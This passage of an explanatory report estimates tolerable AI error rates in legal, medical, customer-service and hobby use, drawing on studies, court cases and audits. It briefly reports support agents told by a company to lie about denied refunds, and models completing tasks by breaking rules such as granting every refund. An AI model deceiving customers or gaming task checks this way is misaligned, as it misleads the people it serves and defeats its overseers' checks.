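Verifying even the 0.1% limit would take 2,995 error-free renewals of apixaban alone, but the first two phases of the pilot cover only 1,250 patients and about 190 drugs. The state's proposed questions about bleeding could partly compensate for this lack of evidence, but like the AI's other questions, they rely on the patient's answers, so both could miss a symptom that the patient forgets. Apixaban renewals should therefore still require a physician's approval. The AI should also have to pass doubtful requests to a physician within a day, because a slow refusal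 can cause the gap in treatment that the system is meant to prevent.

Allergy tablets, which are also in the pilot, don't need this caution. On the figures in the first table, even if the AI got every allergy tablet renewal wrong, one in 100,000 would lead to a serious injury, which is half the rate that the apixaban limit allows.

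## What error rate is tolerable in legal work?

An AI system that does legal work can make three kinds of error, and each needs its own limit. Suppose a lawyer asks it for help recovering a tenant's deposit. It may cite a case that doesn't exist. It may cite a real case that doesn't support the point, such as one about shop leases. Or it may cite the right cases but get the analysis wrong, for example by overlooking that the deadline for suing has passed. The lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up and an unsupported point by reading the case, but catching wrong analysis takes someone who knows that area of law.

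Reducing one kind of error doesn't necessarily reduce the others. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, asked legal scholars to mark essays by three models from 2024 and 2025. Among the answers that received comments, the markers criticised 34% for missing or wrong statutes, but 17% when the researchers had supplied the relevant statutes. Criticism for applying the law poorly to the facts barely changed, from 31% to 28%.

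### Why courts don't tolerate invented cases

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. According to Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the fakes. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's explanation that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

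A tool's low average error rate is no defence, because courts hold whoever files a document responsible for every citation in it. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a brief in a criminal appeal that cited two fictitious cases. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer denied using generative AI to write the section citing them and couldn't explain where the cases came from. Without settling whether AI was used, the court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify their citations either way.

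This strictness makes sense because the person filing can find errors cheaply, while other people pay for the ones the filer misses. If looking up a citation takes $5 of a lawyer's time and an invented one costs the opponent and the court $5,000 to expose, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance that the case is invented exceeds one in 1,000. But a lawyer who skips the check saves $5 while others bear the $5,000 risk, so without a penalty the lawyer has little reason to check. Invented cases can also spread, and *Commit or Abstain?* notes that the documented examples already include judges' own orders.

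Penalties vary widely. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who barred a lawyer from representing his clients in the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000.

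Courts also punish misuse of real cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in his filing didn't exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

California and Texas are considering rules that spell out the duty to check, but neither proposal sets an error rate. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and accounts of what courts held aren't fabricated. The Texas rule covers more than whether a case exists, which matters because a filer can cite a real case and still misquote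 it.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases involving fabricated material by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Of the 2,203 matters in the database in October, 933 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support.

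These counts can't give an error rate for AI because they include only the errors that judges noticed and wrote about. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, calculates one documented incident per 41,000 American cases since 2023. Clio acknowledges that the true rate is almost certainly higher. The 41,000 also includes cases in which nobody used AI, so the rate is a poor measure of the risk to someone who does.

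### How often models invent citations

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case didn't exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The fabrication rate fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

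The researchers based the tasks on filings in which courts had already found fabrications, so ordinary requests might produce fewer fabrications. They also found that newer models cite more cases per document and less famous ones. But obscurity alone can't explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and one of them had the lowest fabrication rate.

Models from late 2026 do much better, at least on statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections it cited, while the cheaper GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%.

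For each of these rates, the table gives the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one invented citation, calculated with the earlier formula for independent claims.

| Model | Source of the rate | Invented citations | 20-citation briefs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (mid-2024) | American cases | 1.23% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | American cases | 6.57% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Thai statutes | 0.2% | 4% |
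| Gemini 4 Argon | Thai statutes | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The last two rows may be too optimistic for a brief that relies on cases. Choi and colleagues tested older models and found that 66.9% of the precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the laws. A law firm would learn more from a test of case citations, such as LegalCiteBench (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), which has roughly 24,000 items.

A search tool helps only if the model uses it. In *NitiBench+*, the leading models invented almost no citations when they could search. Several small models rarely or never searched, and invented up to 23.8% of their citations. A firm testing a product should therefore record whether the product searched before each answer.

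Searching a legal database doesn't prevent the other kinds of error. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* describes a 2024 test of commercial research products on more than 200 questions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the published error rates as 17% to 33%. Those products have since changed. The rates also aren't comparable with those in the table, because they include answers with incorrect information, not just invented citations.

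### Using AI to check citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can catch these errors. They planted mistakes in excerpts from old federal appeal briefs and added some AI-written summaries of cases. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with access to a free case database and the web, and 58.2% without them. Claude Code, a commercial AI agent running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% but raised fewer false alarms.

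| Error | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference from different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated content of a case | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 caught 100% of the invented citations, but the percentages imply that the test included only about 31 of them, so its true miss rate could be as high as 9%. The researchers also created these citations using law reports that don't exist, which may be easier to spot than an invented page in a real report. Both systems did badly on page numbers partly because, for many cases, only paid databases contain them.

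About 59% of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms, compared with 24% of Claude Code's. The share of false alarms would be higher in real briefs, where errors are rarer than in the test. Some false alarms occurred because the free database lacked a real case. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these missing cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds.

An AI checker can replace some of the work of looking up cases, but it can't replace reading them. If 5% of the citations in a draft misstate the case they cite and the checker catches 83% of those, 0.85% of the citations are still wrong. About 16% of 20-citation briefs would contain at least one such error.

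Checking answers with a second model can reduce such errors further, but it makes more work for people. *Commit or Abstain?* tested models on choosing a case's holding, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. When the researcher accepted its answer only if a second, cheaper model agreed, that rate fell to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second check is worthwhile if a wrong holding is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, which is surely true of anything a lawyer plans to file.

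### How often lawyers are wrong

The most detailed comparison of AI with lawyers is Vals AI's *VLAIR* from October 2025. Lawyers from an American firm, who could use any resource except generative AI, scored 69% on 200 research questions. Four AI products scored between 74% and 78% on the same questions. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing its source.

Accuracy made up half of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and readiness to share 10%. In principle, an answer could reach the wrong conclusion and still earn half the marks, so the lawyers' score of 69% doesn't mean that they were wrong 31% of the time.

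The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero. Vals AI attributes this to their shorter answers, which were often correct but left out parts of the reference answer, and so earned partial credit. Two of the AI products failed to respond seven times in total for technical reasons. A firm may prefer a colleague whose answers are often incomplete to a tool that occasionally fails altogether, so it should look at the number of zero scores as well as the average.

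The companies in the study may not be typical, because Vals AI let them withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* reports that at least one major company took part and then withheld its results. The large legal databases that most lawyers use were absent. The article also notes that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep searching, and that the study didn't test research for court filings, where invented cases have caused the most trouble.

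Lawyers' performance also depends on the task. In an earlier Vals AI study, from February 2025, lawyers scored 50.3% on summarising documents and 80.2% on putting events in order. They beat the AI products at marking up contracts and searching company filings, but not at answering questions about documents. A single human baseline for "legal work" would therefore be misleading.

Little is known about how often lawyers made citation errors before language models. The best clue comes from Liu and colleagues, whose checker incidentally found 17 clear errors in federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. Most were misspelled names or wrong numbers, such as volume 624 instead of 642, but a few were misquotations. If all 17 came from the test set of roughly 1,350 citations, the error rate was about 1.3%. The true rate is probably higher, since the researchers looked for errors only where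 the checker had flagged a problem.

None of the 17 was clearly an invented case. Lawyers rarely cited cases that didn't exist, though a court in Puerto Rico discussed one such citation in 2009. A model that invents 0.2% of its citations could therefore get page numbers and spelling wrong less often than lawyers do, but invent cases much more often, which is the error that courts punish most.

Legal research done without AI also contains fabrications. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Students using a tool that searched a legal database had about the same fabrication rate as those without AI. Those using OpenAI's o1-preview, which didn't search, wrote better analysis but introduced more fabrications. The best tool for analysis may therefore be the wrong one for citations, and a firm can use a different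 tool for each task.

### People without a lawyer

Most of the court decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks. These litigants may also have the most to gain from AI, because many can't afford a lawyer and would otherwise write their arguments without help. Charlotin told Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that AI has improved access to justice despite the errors.

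But they are also the least able to check what AI gives them. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 per search, so checking 20 citations could cost up to $2,000. CourtListener, a free American database, had no match for about 10% of the citations in the old appeal briefs. Someone who looked up 20 genuine citations there would, on average, fail to find two, and might not be able to tell whether those cases were missing from the database or invented. Canada has a free national database with nearly complete coverage since 2001, so a tribunal there could reasonably expect people to check their citations with a simple search.

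Sanctions can be severe for someone without a lawyer. In a 2023 Maine case, a court dismissed a litigant's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's costs after a filing that included two invented cases.

Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising penalties without making citations easier to check, people without lawyers may stop using AI.

Courts can't accept invented cases from anyone, because the opponent has to search for them no matter who filed the brief. But courts can adjust the penalty to the filer's ability to check citations. A court with access to a paid database could check every citation on filing, then give an unrepresented person a week to replace any it couldn't find. Lawyers wouldn't need the extra week because they can check the citations themselves.

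### A limit for internal research

Consider a law firm whose lawyers ask an AI system research questions and use the answers in internal memos. The unit is an answer that reaches the wrong conclusion or omits a case that would change it. The figures are illustrative:

1. A right answer saves $100 of a lawyer's time, after the lawyer has read the main cases.
2. Lawyers catch 90% of wrong answers, and each one they catch wastes $300 of their time.
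3. A wrong answer that nobody catches costs the client and the firm $10,000.

A wrong answer then costs an average of 0.9 × $300 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,270. The break-even error rate is 100/1,370, or 7.3%, so 5% would be a sensible limit. The firm could check that the AI meets this limit by testing it on 208 questions and allowing at most five wrong answers. If lawyers caught only half of the wrong answers, the break-even rate would fall to 1.9%, and a 5% limit would be far too loose.

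Invented cases do less harm in a memo, since a lawyer who tries to open one loses only a few minutes. But someone may later copy the citation from the memo into a brief, so each memo should mark which cases a person has opened and read.

### A limit for court filings

The lawyer who signs a brief should open every case it cites. The firm still needs a numerical limit, because lawyers sometimes skip this check. If a firm files 500 briefs a year with 20 citations each, and wants at most one invented citation to reach a court every ten years, its limit is one in 100,000 citations.

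Suppose software looks up every citation, a lawyer then opens every case, and each check misses 5% of invented citations. If the misses are independent, 0.25% of invented citations get past both checks. The AI could then invent up to 0.4% of its citations, and at most 1 in 100,000 citations would be invented and go undetected. The firm could verify the 0.4% limit with 95% confidence by testing 748 citations and finding none invented.

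| Citations the AI invents | Invented citations that reach a court |
|---|---|
| 6.57% | 1.6 a year |
| 1.23% | One every 3 years |
| 0.4% | One every 10 years |
| 0.2% | One every 20 years |

If lawyers stop opening the cited cases because the software has approved them, an AI at the 0.4% limit would put two invented citations before a court each year. The firm should test each check separately with planted fakes. Even if a check catches every fake, the firm needs 59 of them to show at 95% confidence that the check misses no more than 5%.

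Some citations are to real cases that don't support the point. For these, the firm can use its own error rate from before it adopted AI as the baseline. Suppose an audit of its older briefs finds this fault in 2% of citations. If its lawyers catch 75% of such errors when they read the cases, the AI can make them in up to 8% of citations without exceeding that baseline. The firm has no comparable count for errors in legal analysis, so a senior lawyer should review the argument as if a junior colleague had written it.

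### A limit for advice to the public

Suppose a free service answers tenants' questions about eviction notices, and nobody checks the answers. An error is an answer that would lead a tenant to lose a legal right. Without the service, half of the users could see a legal aid adviser, who would be wrong 4% of the time. The other half would act alone and go wrong 30% of the time.

With an error rate of 10%, the service would cause 60 extra mistakes per 1,000 people in the first group and prevent 200 per 1,000 in the second. It would reduce mistakes overall but leave half of its users worse off. A limit of 4% is therefore right for a service open to everyone, and 10% would be defensible for one that serves only people whom legal aid has turned away.

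Answers about deadlines need a stricter error limit, such as 0.5%, because a tenant who misses a deadline often can't undo the harm. The service could use ordinary software to calculate the dates from the court's rules, and could verify that it meets the limit by testing 598 answers and finding no errors.

The service should also show a case only if it can link to a free copy of the decision. It would leave out some real cases found only in paid databases, but its users couldn't have read those anyway.

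## What error rate is tolerable in customer service?

Most mistakes in customer service do less harm than mistakes in medicine or law, and the company can often correct them. But the same chatbot may give out a shop's opening hours and cancel orders, so it needs several error limits. A wrong answer can do four kinds of damage.

| Damage | Example | Can the company reverse it? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
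| Wasted time | A link to the wrong help page | No, but the loss is small | The customer |
| Wrong price or policy | Telling a customer that the shop never takes back sale items | Yes, until the customer acts on it | Usually the customer |
| False promise | Offering a refund that the shop's rules don't allow | Only by keeping the promise or paying compensation | The customer, unless the company honours it |
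| Wrong action | Cancelling the wrong order | Sometimes, but not if the item has sold out | The company for an excess refund, the customer for a lost order |

Chatbots sometimes invent policies. CMSWire describes how the support chatbot for Cursor, a coding tool, made up a rule limiting the number of devices per account. Other errors benefit the company. If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that it's too late to return a kettle, she may keep it, and the shop saves a refund without hearing a complaint. The shop should therefore count wrongful refusals separately from other errors.

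Customers also seem to judge errors by their consequences. *LLM Hallucinations in Conversational AI for Customer Service* (2025), by researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and a chatbot company, surveyed 274 potential users. Every type of fabrication could undermine their trust, but they considered wrong information especially bad when it could harm the user. The survey supports stricter limits on such errors but doesn't establish what those limits should be.

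### How often staff are wrong

Government auditors have measured human error by posing as customers. In 2025, staff from TIGTA, the inspectorate for the American tax agency (the IRS), visited IRS walk-in offices unannounced and asked one of three tax questions. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026) reports that they got a wrong answer in 28 of the 61 visits in which they received full assistance (46%). They graded the answers against the software that IRS staff are supposed to use for these questions. But they didn't choose the offices at random, and 20 of the 28 errors were on one question, about recovering a share of a couple's joint refund.

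The IRS did much better when the auditors listened to real calls. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026) found inaccurate information in 14 (7%) of 200 recorded calls from early 2025.

For the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 calls to the agency to ask general tax questions and checked 153 recorded calls.

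| Share of answers that were wrong | Auditors' test questions | General questions in recorded calls | Account questions in recorded calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 83% | 50% | 7% |
| Benefits | 44% | 11% | 2% |
| Business taxes | 46% | 20% | 29% |

The middle column is based on only about ten calls per row. Still, staff usually did better on questions about a caller's own account, such as the status of an application, and these make up about 80% of calls. With that mix, staff would get about 16% of individual-tax questions wrong. A chatbot that can't see anyone's account should instead be compared with the staff error rate on general questions. Omissions also matter, since 56% of answers to the auditors' benefits questions were accurate but only 33% were complete.

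Audits of American helplines two decades ago found similar problems. *Medicare* (2004), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, describes 420 test calls to the helpline for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Staff answered 61% of the calls accurately and 29% inaccurately or incompletely, and the other 10% got no answer. One employee thought "trunk strength", which means upper-body strength, meant space in the trunk of a car.

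In a follow-up audit, 67% of 500 calls got complete and accurate answers, according to Government Executive's *GAO critical of Medicare's information on drug benefit* (2006). In GAO's *Call Centers Need to Improve Responses to Policy-Oriented Questions from Providers* (2004), only 4% of 300 answers to healthcare providers' questions about Medicare policy were correct and complete. These audits are too old to provide a baseline for today's staff, but they show how much the choice of questions affects the result.

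Organisations' own quality scores are often too generous, so they are an unreliable baseline for human accuracy. GAO found that routine monitoring put the Medicare helpline's accuracy at about 94% in the same month that a study of specific questions put it at 39% to 69%. The monitors could pass an answer that was only partly right. In Canada, the tax agency rated every business-tax call in a sample accurate and complete, while auditors judged 90% of them accurate and 50% complete.

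Even a properly measured human error rate can be too high to use as the limit for a chatbot. A tax agency whose staff get 83% of answers wrong shouldn't accept the same error rate from a chatbot. Similarly, French tram operators can't use a system with known safety failings as their reference.

### How often AI is wrong

The Canadian auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, which got two right. Other public AI tools got five right. According to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), that version of Charlie followed fixed rules, so its score is weak evidence about generative AI. Six questions are also too few to measure an error rate. A tool that gets one of six wrong could have a true error rate as high as 58%, and a tool that gets four wrong could have a rate as low as 27%.

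iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that Charlie met the 70% accuracy threshold, or 30% error limit, in the Canada Revenue Agency's own tests. A generative version introduced in November 2025 scored about 90% before release. The agency said it couldn't confirm Charlie's accuracy in use without reviewing every interaction, but checking a random sample of 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about two percentage points. People have asked Charlie more than 18 million questions, and a 10% error rate across 18 million answers would mean 1.8 million wrong ones.

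TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) found that the IRS made its live chat service permanent in June 2025 without assessing the accuracy or effectiveness of its chat tools. TIGTA also found 29 chatbot responses that gave too little information.

Chatbots that carry out tasks need a different test, because a polite and plausible reply can hide a wrong refund. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 507 tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order under a company's rules. The models talked to a simulated customer and used the company's software. An attempt succeeded only if the final records were right and nothing else had changed.

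Each model tried each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9%. A company that stops testing a task once the model succeeds could therefore badly overestimate the model's reliability.

Claude Opus 5's failures cluster in particular tasks, so a company could automate the tasks the model handles reliably and give the rest to staff. If the failures had been spread randomly, the model would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of tasks. Identifying the reliable tasks would take more than 20 attempts at each, because 20 straight successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate on a task is below 14%.

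Models with similar success rates can also differ in how often they do damage. Li and colleagues gave each failure one main cause. A wrong change to the records was the main cause of failure in about 0.7% of Claude Opus 5's attempts and 2.9% of GPT-5.4's (2.0% and 8.3% of their failures), although GPT-5.4 succeeded almost as often overall (65.4%). The true rates could be higher, because failures with another main cause may also have left wrong records. Real customers may also be less cooperative than the simulated ones.

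Tests of support agents also need to cover false promises. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks the agent to issue a credit and confirm it to the customer, but the agent has no tool for issuing credits. In another, the company instructs the agent never to admit that it has denied a refund and to say instead that the request is with the finance department. An agent that obeys lies to the customer, and an error rate should count that lie even though the company asked for it.

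A model can also complete a task by breaking the rules, for example by granting every refund. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends reporting rule compliance separately from task success and setting minimum acceptable results before testing.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known dispute over a chatbot's mistake concerns a bereavement fare. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's advice that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the discount after travel.

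Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price and applied for the discount within a week. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, or to check one against the other. In its third defence, the airline relied on contract terms that it never produced.

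The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees, and refused to deduct a $200 coupon he hadn't accepted. Business Law Today notes that the decision, though not from a court, is a reminder that companies are responsible for their AI tools.

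The tribunal judged a single answer, so a low overall error rate wouldn't have settled the claim. Evidence of careful testing might help a company show that it took reasonable care, but Air Canada didn't even explain what kind of chatbot it used.

A company that has to honour its chatbot's errors has a reason to count the errors that lead to claims, but not the rest. Suppose a right answer about fares saves an airline $5 and a wrong one costs a customer $650. Counting the customer's loss, the chatbot breaks even at an error rate of 5/655, or 0.8%. But few people would pursue $650 through months of emails and a tribunal. If only one affected customer in 20 claims the money, a wrong answer costs the airline an average of $32.50, and the airline breaks even at an error rate of 13.3%.

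The airline could close most of that gap by searching its chat logs after each valid complaint and paying everyone who lost money because of the same wrong answer. Correcting the chatbot helps only future customers. The Canadian auditors found that the tax agency didn't contact callers with the right information even after its own reviewers spotted a mistake.

### Limits for one support line

Suppose the shop's chatbot answers questions about opening hours and refund terms, and can also change or cancel orders. It can pass any request to a person. The figures are illustrative:

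1. Passing on a request costs the shop $6 of staff time and the customer ten minutes of waiting, worth $2.
2. Staff make errors in 1% of answers about opening hours, 3% of answers about refund terms and 0.2% of account actions.
3. An error costs $20, $100 or $1,000 respectively, whoever makes it.

Handing a request to staff saves money when it avoids more than $8 in expected losses. The chatbot should therefore hand over a request when its chance of error exceeds the staff's error rate by more than $8 divided by the cost of an error.

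| Request | Hand over if the chance of error exceeds | Limit on the chatbot's average error rate | Error-free test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 41% | 5% | 59 |
| Refund terms | 11% | 3% | 99 |
| Account actions | 1% | 0.2% | 1,497 |

The average limits are stricter than the handover thresholds because the shop keeps the $6 while its customers bear many of the errors. For opening hours, customers still gain overall at the 5% limit, because they save $2 of waiting and lose an average of $0.80 from the extra errors. For refund terms and account actions, the limit is the staff's own error rate, because it would be unfair for a few customers to lose $100 or $1,000 so that others can avoid a short wait. The shop should also apply the 3% limit separately to customers who are entitled to a refund, to catch a chatbot that wrongly turns them away.

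The shop can make the limit for account actions easier to meet by asking customers to confirm each change before it takes effect. If customers catch 80% of wrong actions, the chatbot can get 1% wrong before confirmation and still meet the limit, and the shop can verify that 1% with 299 error-free cases. It should first measure the share of wrong actions that test customers catch, because people may click "confirm" without reading.

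Long queues make it less attractive to hand callers over to staff. Callers to Canada's tax agency waited an average of 31 minutes for staff, who then spent 16 minutes on each call. If a caller's time is worth $12 an hour and an employee's $30, each handover costs about $14, and the tolerable error rate for refund terms rises from 11% to 17%.

Handing a question to a person also helps only if that person is more likely to be right. If the shop's staff got refund terms wrong as often as the Canadian staff got the auditors' individual-tax questions wrong, passing on a doubtful question would usually add a wait without improving the answer. The shop would need to train its staff before relying on them as a backup.

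## What error rate is tolerable in hobby and everyday use?

More errors seem tolerable in hobbies than in customer service. Little usually depends on the answer, and the person asking has chosen to use the tool. Many mistakes also become obvious on their own. If a chatbot gives a knitter the wrong number of stitches for a scarf, she will notice after a few rows and lose part of an evening. She may still have enjoyed designing the scarf with it.

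In fiction, fabrication is harmless only where the user wants the system to make something up. Someone planning a fantasy game who asks for the legend of a ruined lighthouse wants an invented keeper, and there are no facts about him to get wrong. But a novelist who asks whether London had gas street lamps in 1840 needs a true answer.

### Where the hobby label fails

Wrong advice about some hobbies and household tasks can kill. Boiling jars of green beans doesn't destroy the spores that cause botulism, so beans need the higher temperature of a pressure canner. A deadly jar can look and smell normal. A chatbot that tells a homeowner to fit a larger circuit breaker because the old one keeps tripping may cause a fire inside a wall. A single human paracetamol tablet can kill a cat. People often discover these mistakes only after the harm is done.

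Several tests have measured how often AI misidentifies wild mushrooms. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tested three phone apps on photographs of 78 specimens, and the best app correctly identified 49%. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes a newer test of 12 tools on more than 100 photographs. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven, and the worst was wrong more than nine times in ten.

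The software company Quesma tested general AI models on 1,040 photographs of 55 mushroom species. Each model had to list the five most likely species and nothing else. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, and its first guess was wrong for 36% of the photographs. Most errors were harmless, such as confusing two edible mushrooms. The dangerous error for a forager is naming an edible species for a poisonous mushroom, which the best models did about 12% of the time.

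Suppose a forager photographs 100 mushrooms, ten of them poisonous, and the model labels all the edible ones and 12% of the poisonous ones as edible. About 1.3% of the mushrooms labeled edible are poisonous. If the forager eats 30 of the mushrooms labeled edible, the chance that at least one is poisonous is about one in three.

Models are more careful when they can answer freely. Quesma showed nine of them 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and asked what each mushroom was. Only one of the 3,240 answers called a poisonous mushroom edible without a warning. In that answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash mistook a brown roll-rim for a shiitake. But a warning prevents harm only if people heed it. If a model names an edible species for 12% of poisonous mushrooms and 5% of foragers ignore its warning, people will eat six of every 1,000 poisonous mushrooms they photograph.

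People without training do badly too. Schanz and Remmele (2026), in *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, showed pictures of 12 fungi to 747 German laypeople, who on average identified 16.7% of them. When participants gave a verdict on a toxic or inedible species, they called it edible 28.6% of the time. The best models might therefore beat laypeople, although the two tests used different species and pictures.

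However, people who don't recognise a mushroom can leave it in the ground. In the same survey, 34% of participants gave lack of knowledge as their reason for not collecting mushrooms. If such people start collecting because of an app, it can cause more poisonings even though it identifies mushrooms better than they do. The app should therefore be judged against what people would have eaten without it.

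There is weak evidence that this is happening. 张 (2026), in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高*, reports that a family of three in Guizhou, China, fell ill in July 2026 after an AI tool labelled their mushrooms non-toxic. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reports 211 mushroom poisonings in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, France, in October 2026, up from 74 a year earlier, and blames identification apps. These counts don't show how many victims had used an app, and a good mushroom season would also raise them. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, is more cautious, writing that French specialists "suspect" AI.

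France's food safety agency, ANSES, advises people not to eat any mushroom identified with a phone app. The medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* adds that false reassurance from an app can delay treatment for someone who has already eaten a poisonous mushroom.

A plant identification app can do well on ordinary species and badly on dangerous ones. Scimex's *Using plant ID apps to forage could land you a deadly dinner* describes a test of six apps on 38 plants. Plant Snap was one of the two most accurate, with an error rate of about one in eight. *A repeatable scoring system for assessing Smartphone applications* cites another test, in which Plant Snap identified only one of 17 toxic plants. An error rate of one in eight is tolerable for someone naming flowers on a walk, but the app's failure on toxic plants makes it unsafe for choosing wild plants to eat.

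### How often everyday answers are wrong

Everyday use includes asking about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists from 22 public broadcasters to assess more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but that figure includes missing or misleading sources as well as factual errors. Major accuracy problems, including fabricated details and outdated facts, affected 20%. The broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, and newer versions of the assistants may do better.

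Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach people who may never have chosen to use a chatbot. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the start-up Oumi tested them for the New York Times with 4,326 short factual questions. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them to a newer model.

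But the answers became harder to check. The share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Even with the rise in accuracy, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that the study had "serious holes". The Decoder also points out that the study didn't test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results.

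TechSpot estimates that Google could be giving more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. This would require all of its roughly 5 trillion searches a year to produce an Overview and one in ten Overviews to be wrong, as in the test. If only a fifth of searches produced an Overview and 2% of those were wrong, the total would be about 2.3 million an hour.

Even a low error rate produces many errors when a system has many users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each asked ChatGPT one factual question a week and 1% of the answers were wrong, it would give 12 million wrong answers a week.

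That total is a poor measure of safety. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns something dangerous, such as home canning or wiring. At the same error rate, 12,000 of the wrong answers would be on those subjects. Cutting the error rate on them to 0.1% would prevent 10,800 of those errors a week, but the total would still be almost 12 million.

### A limit for each question

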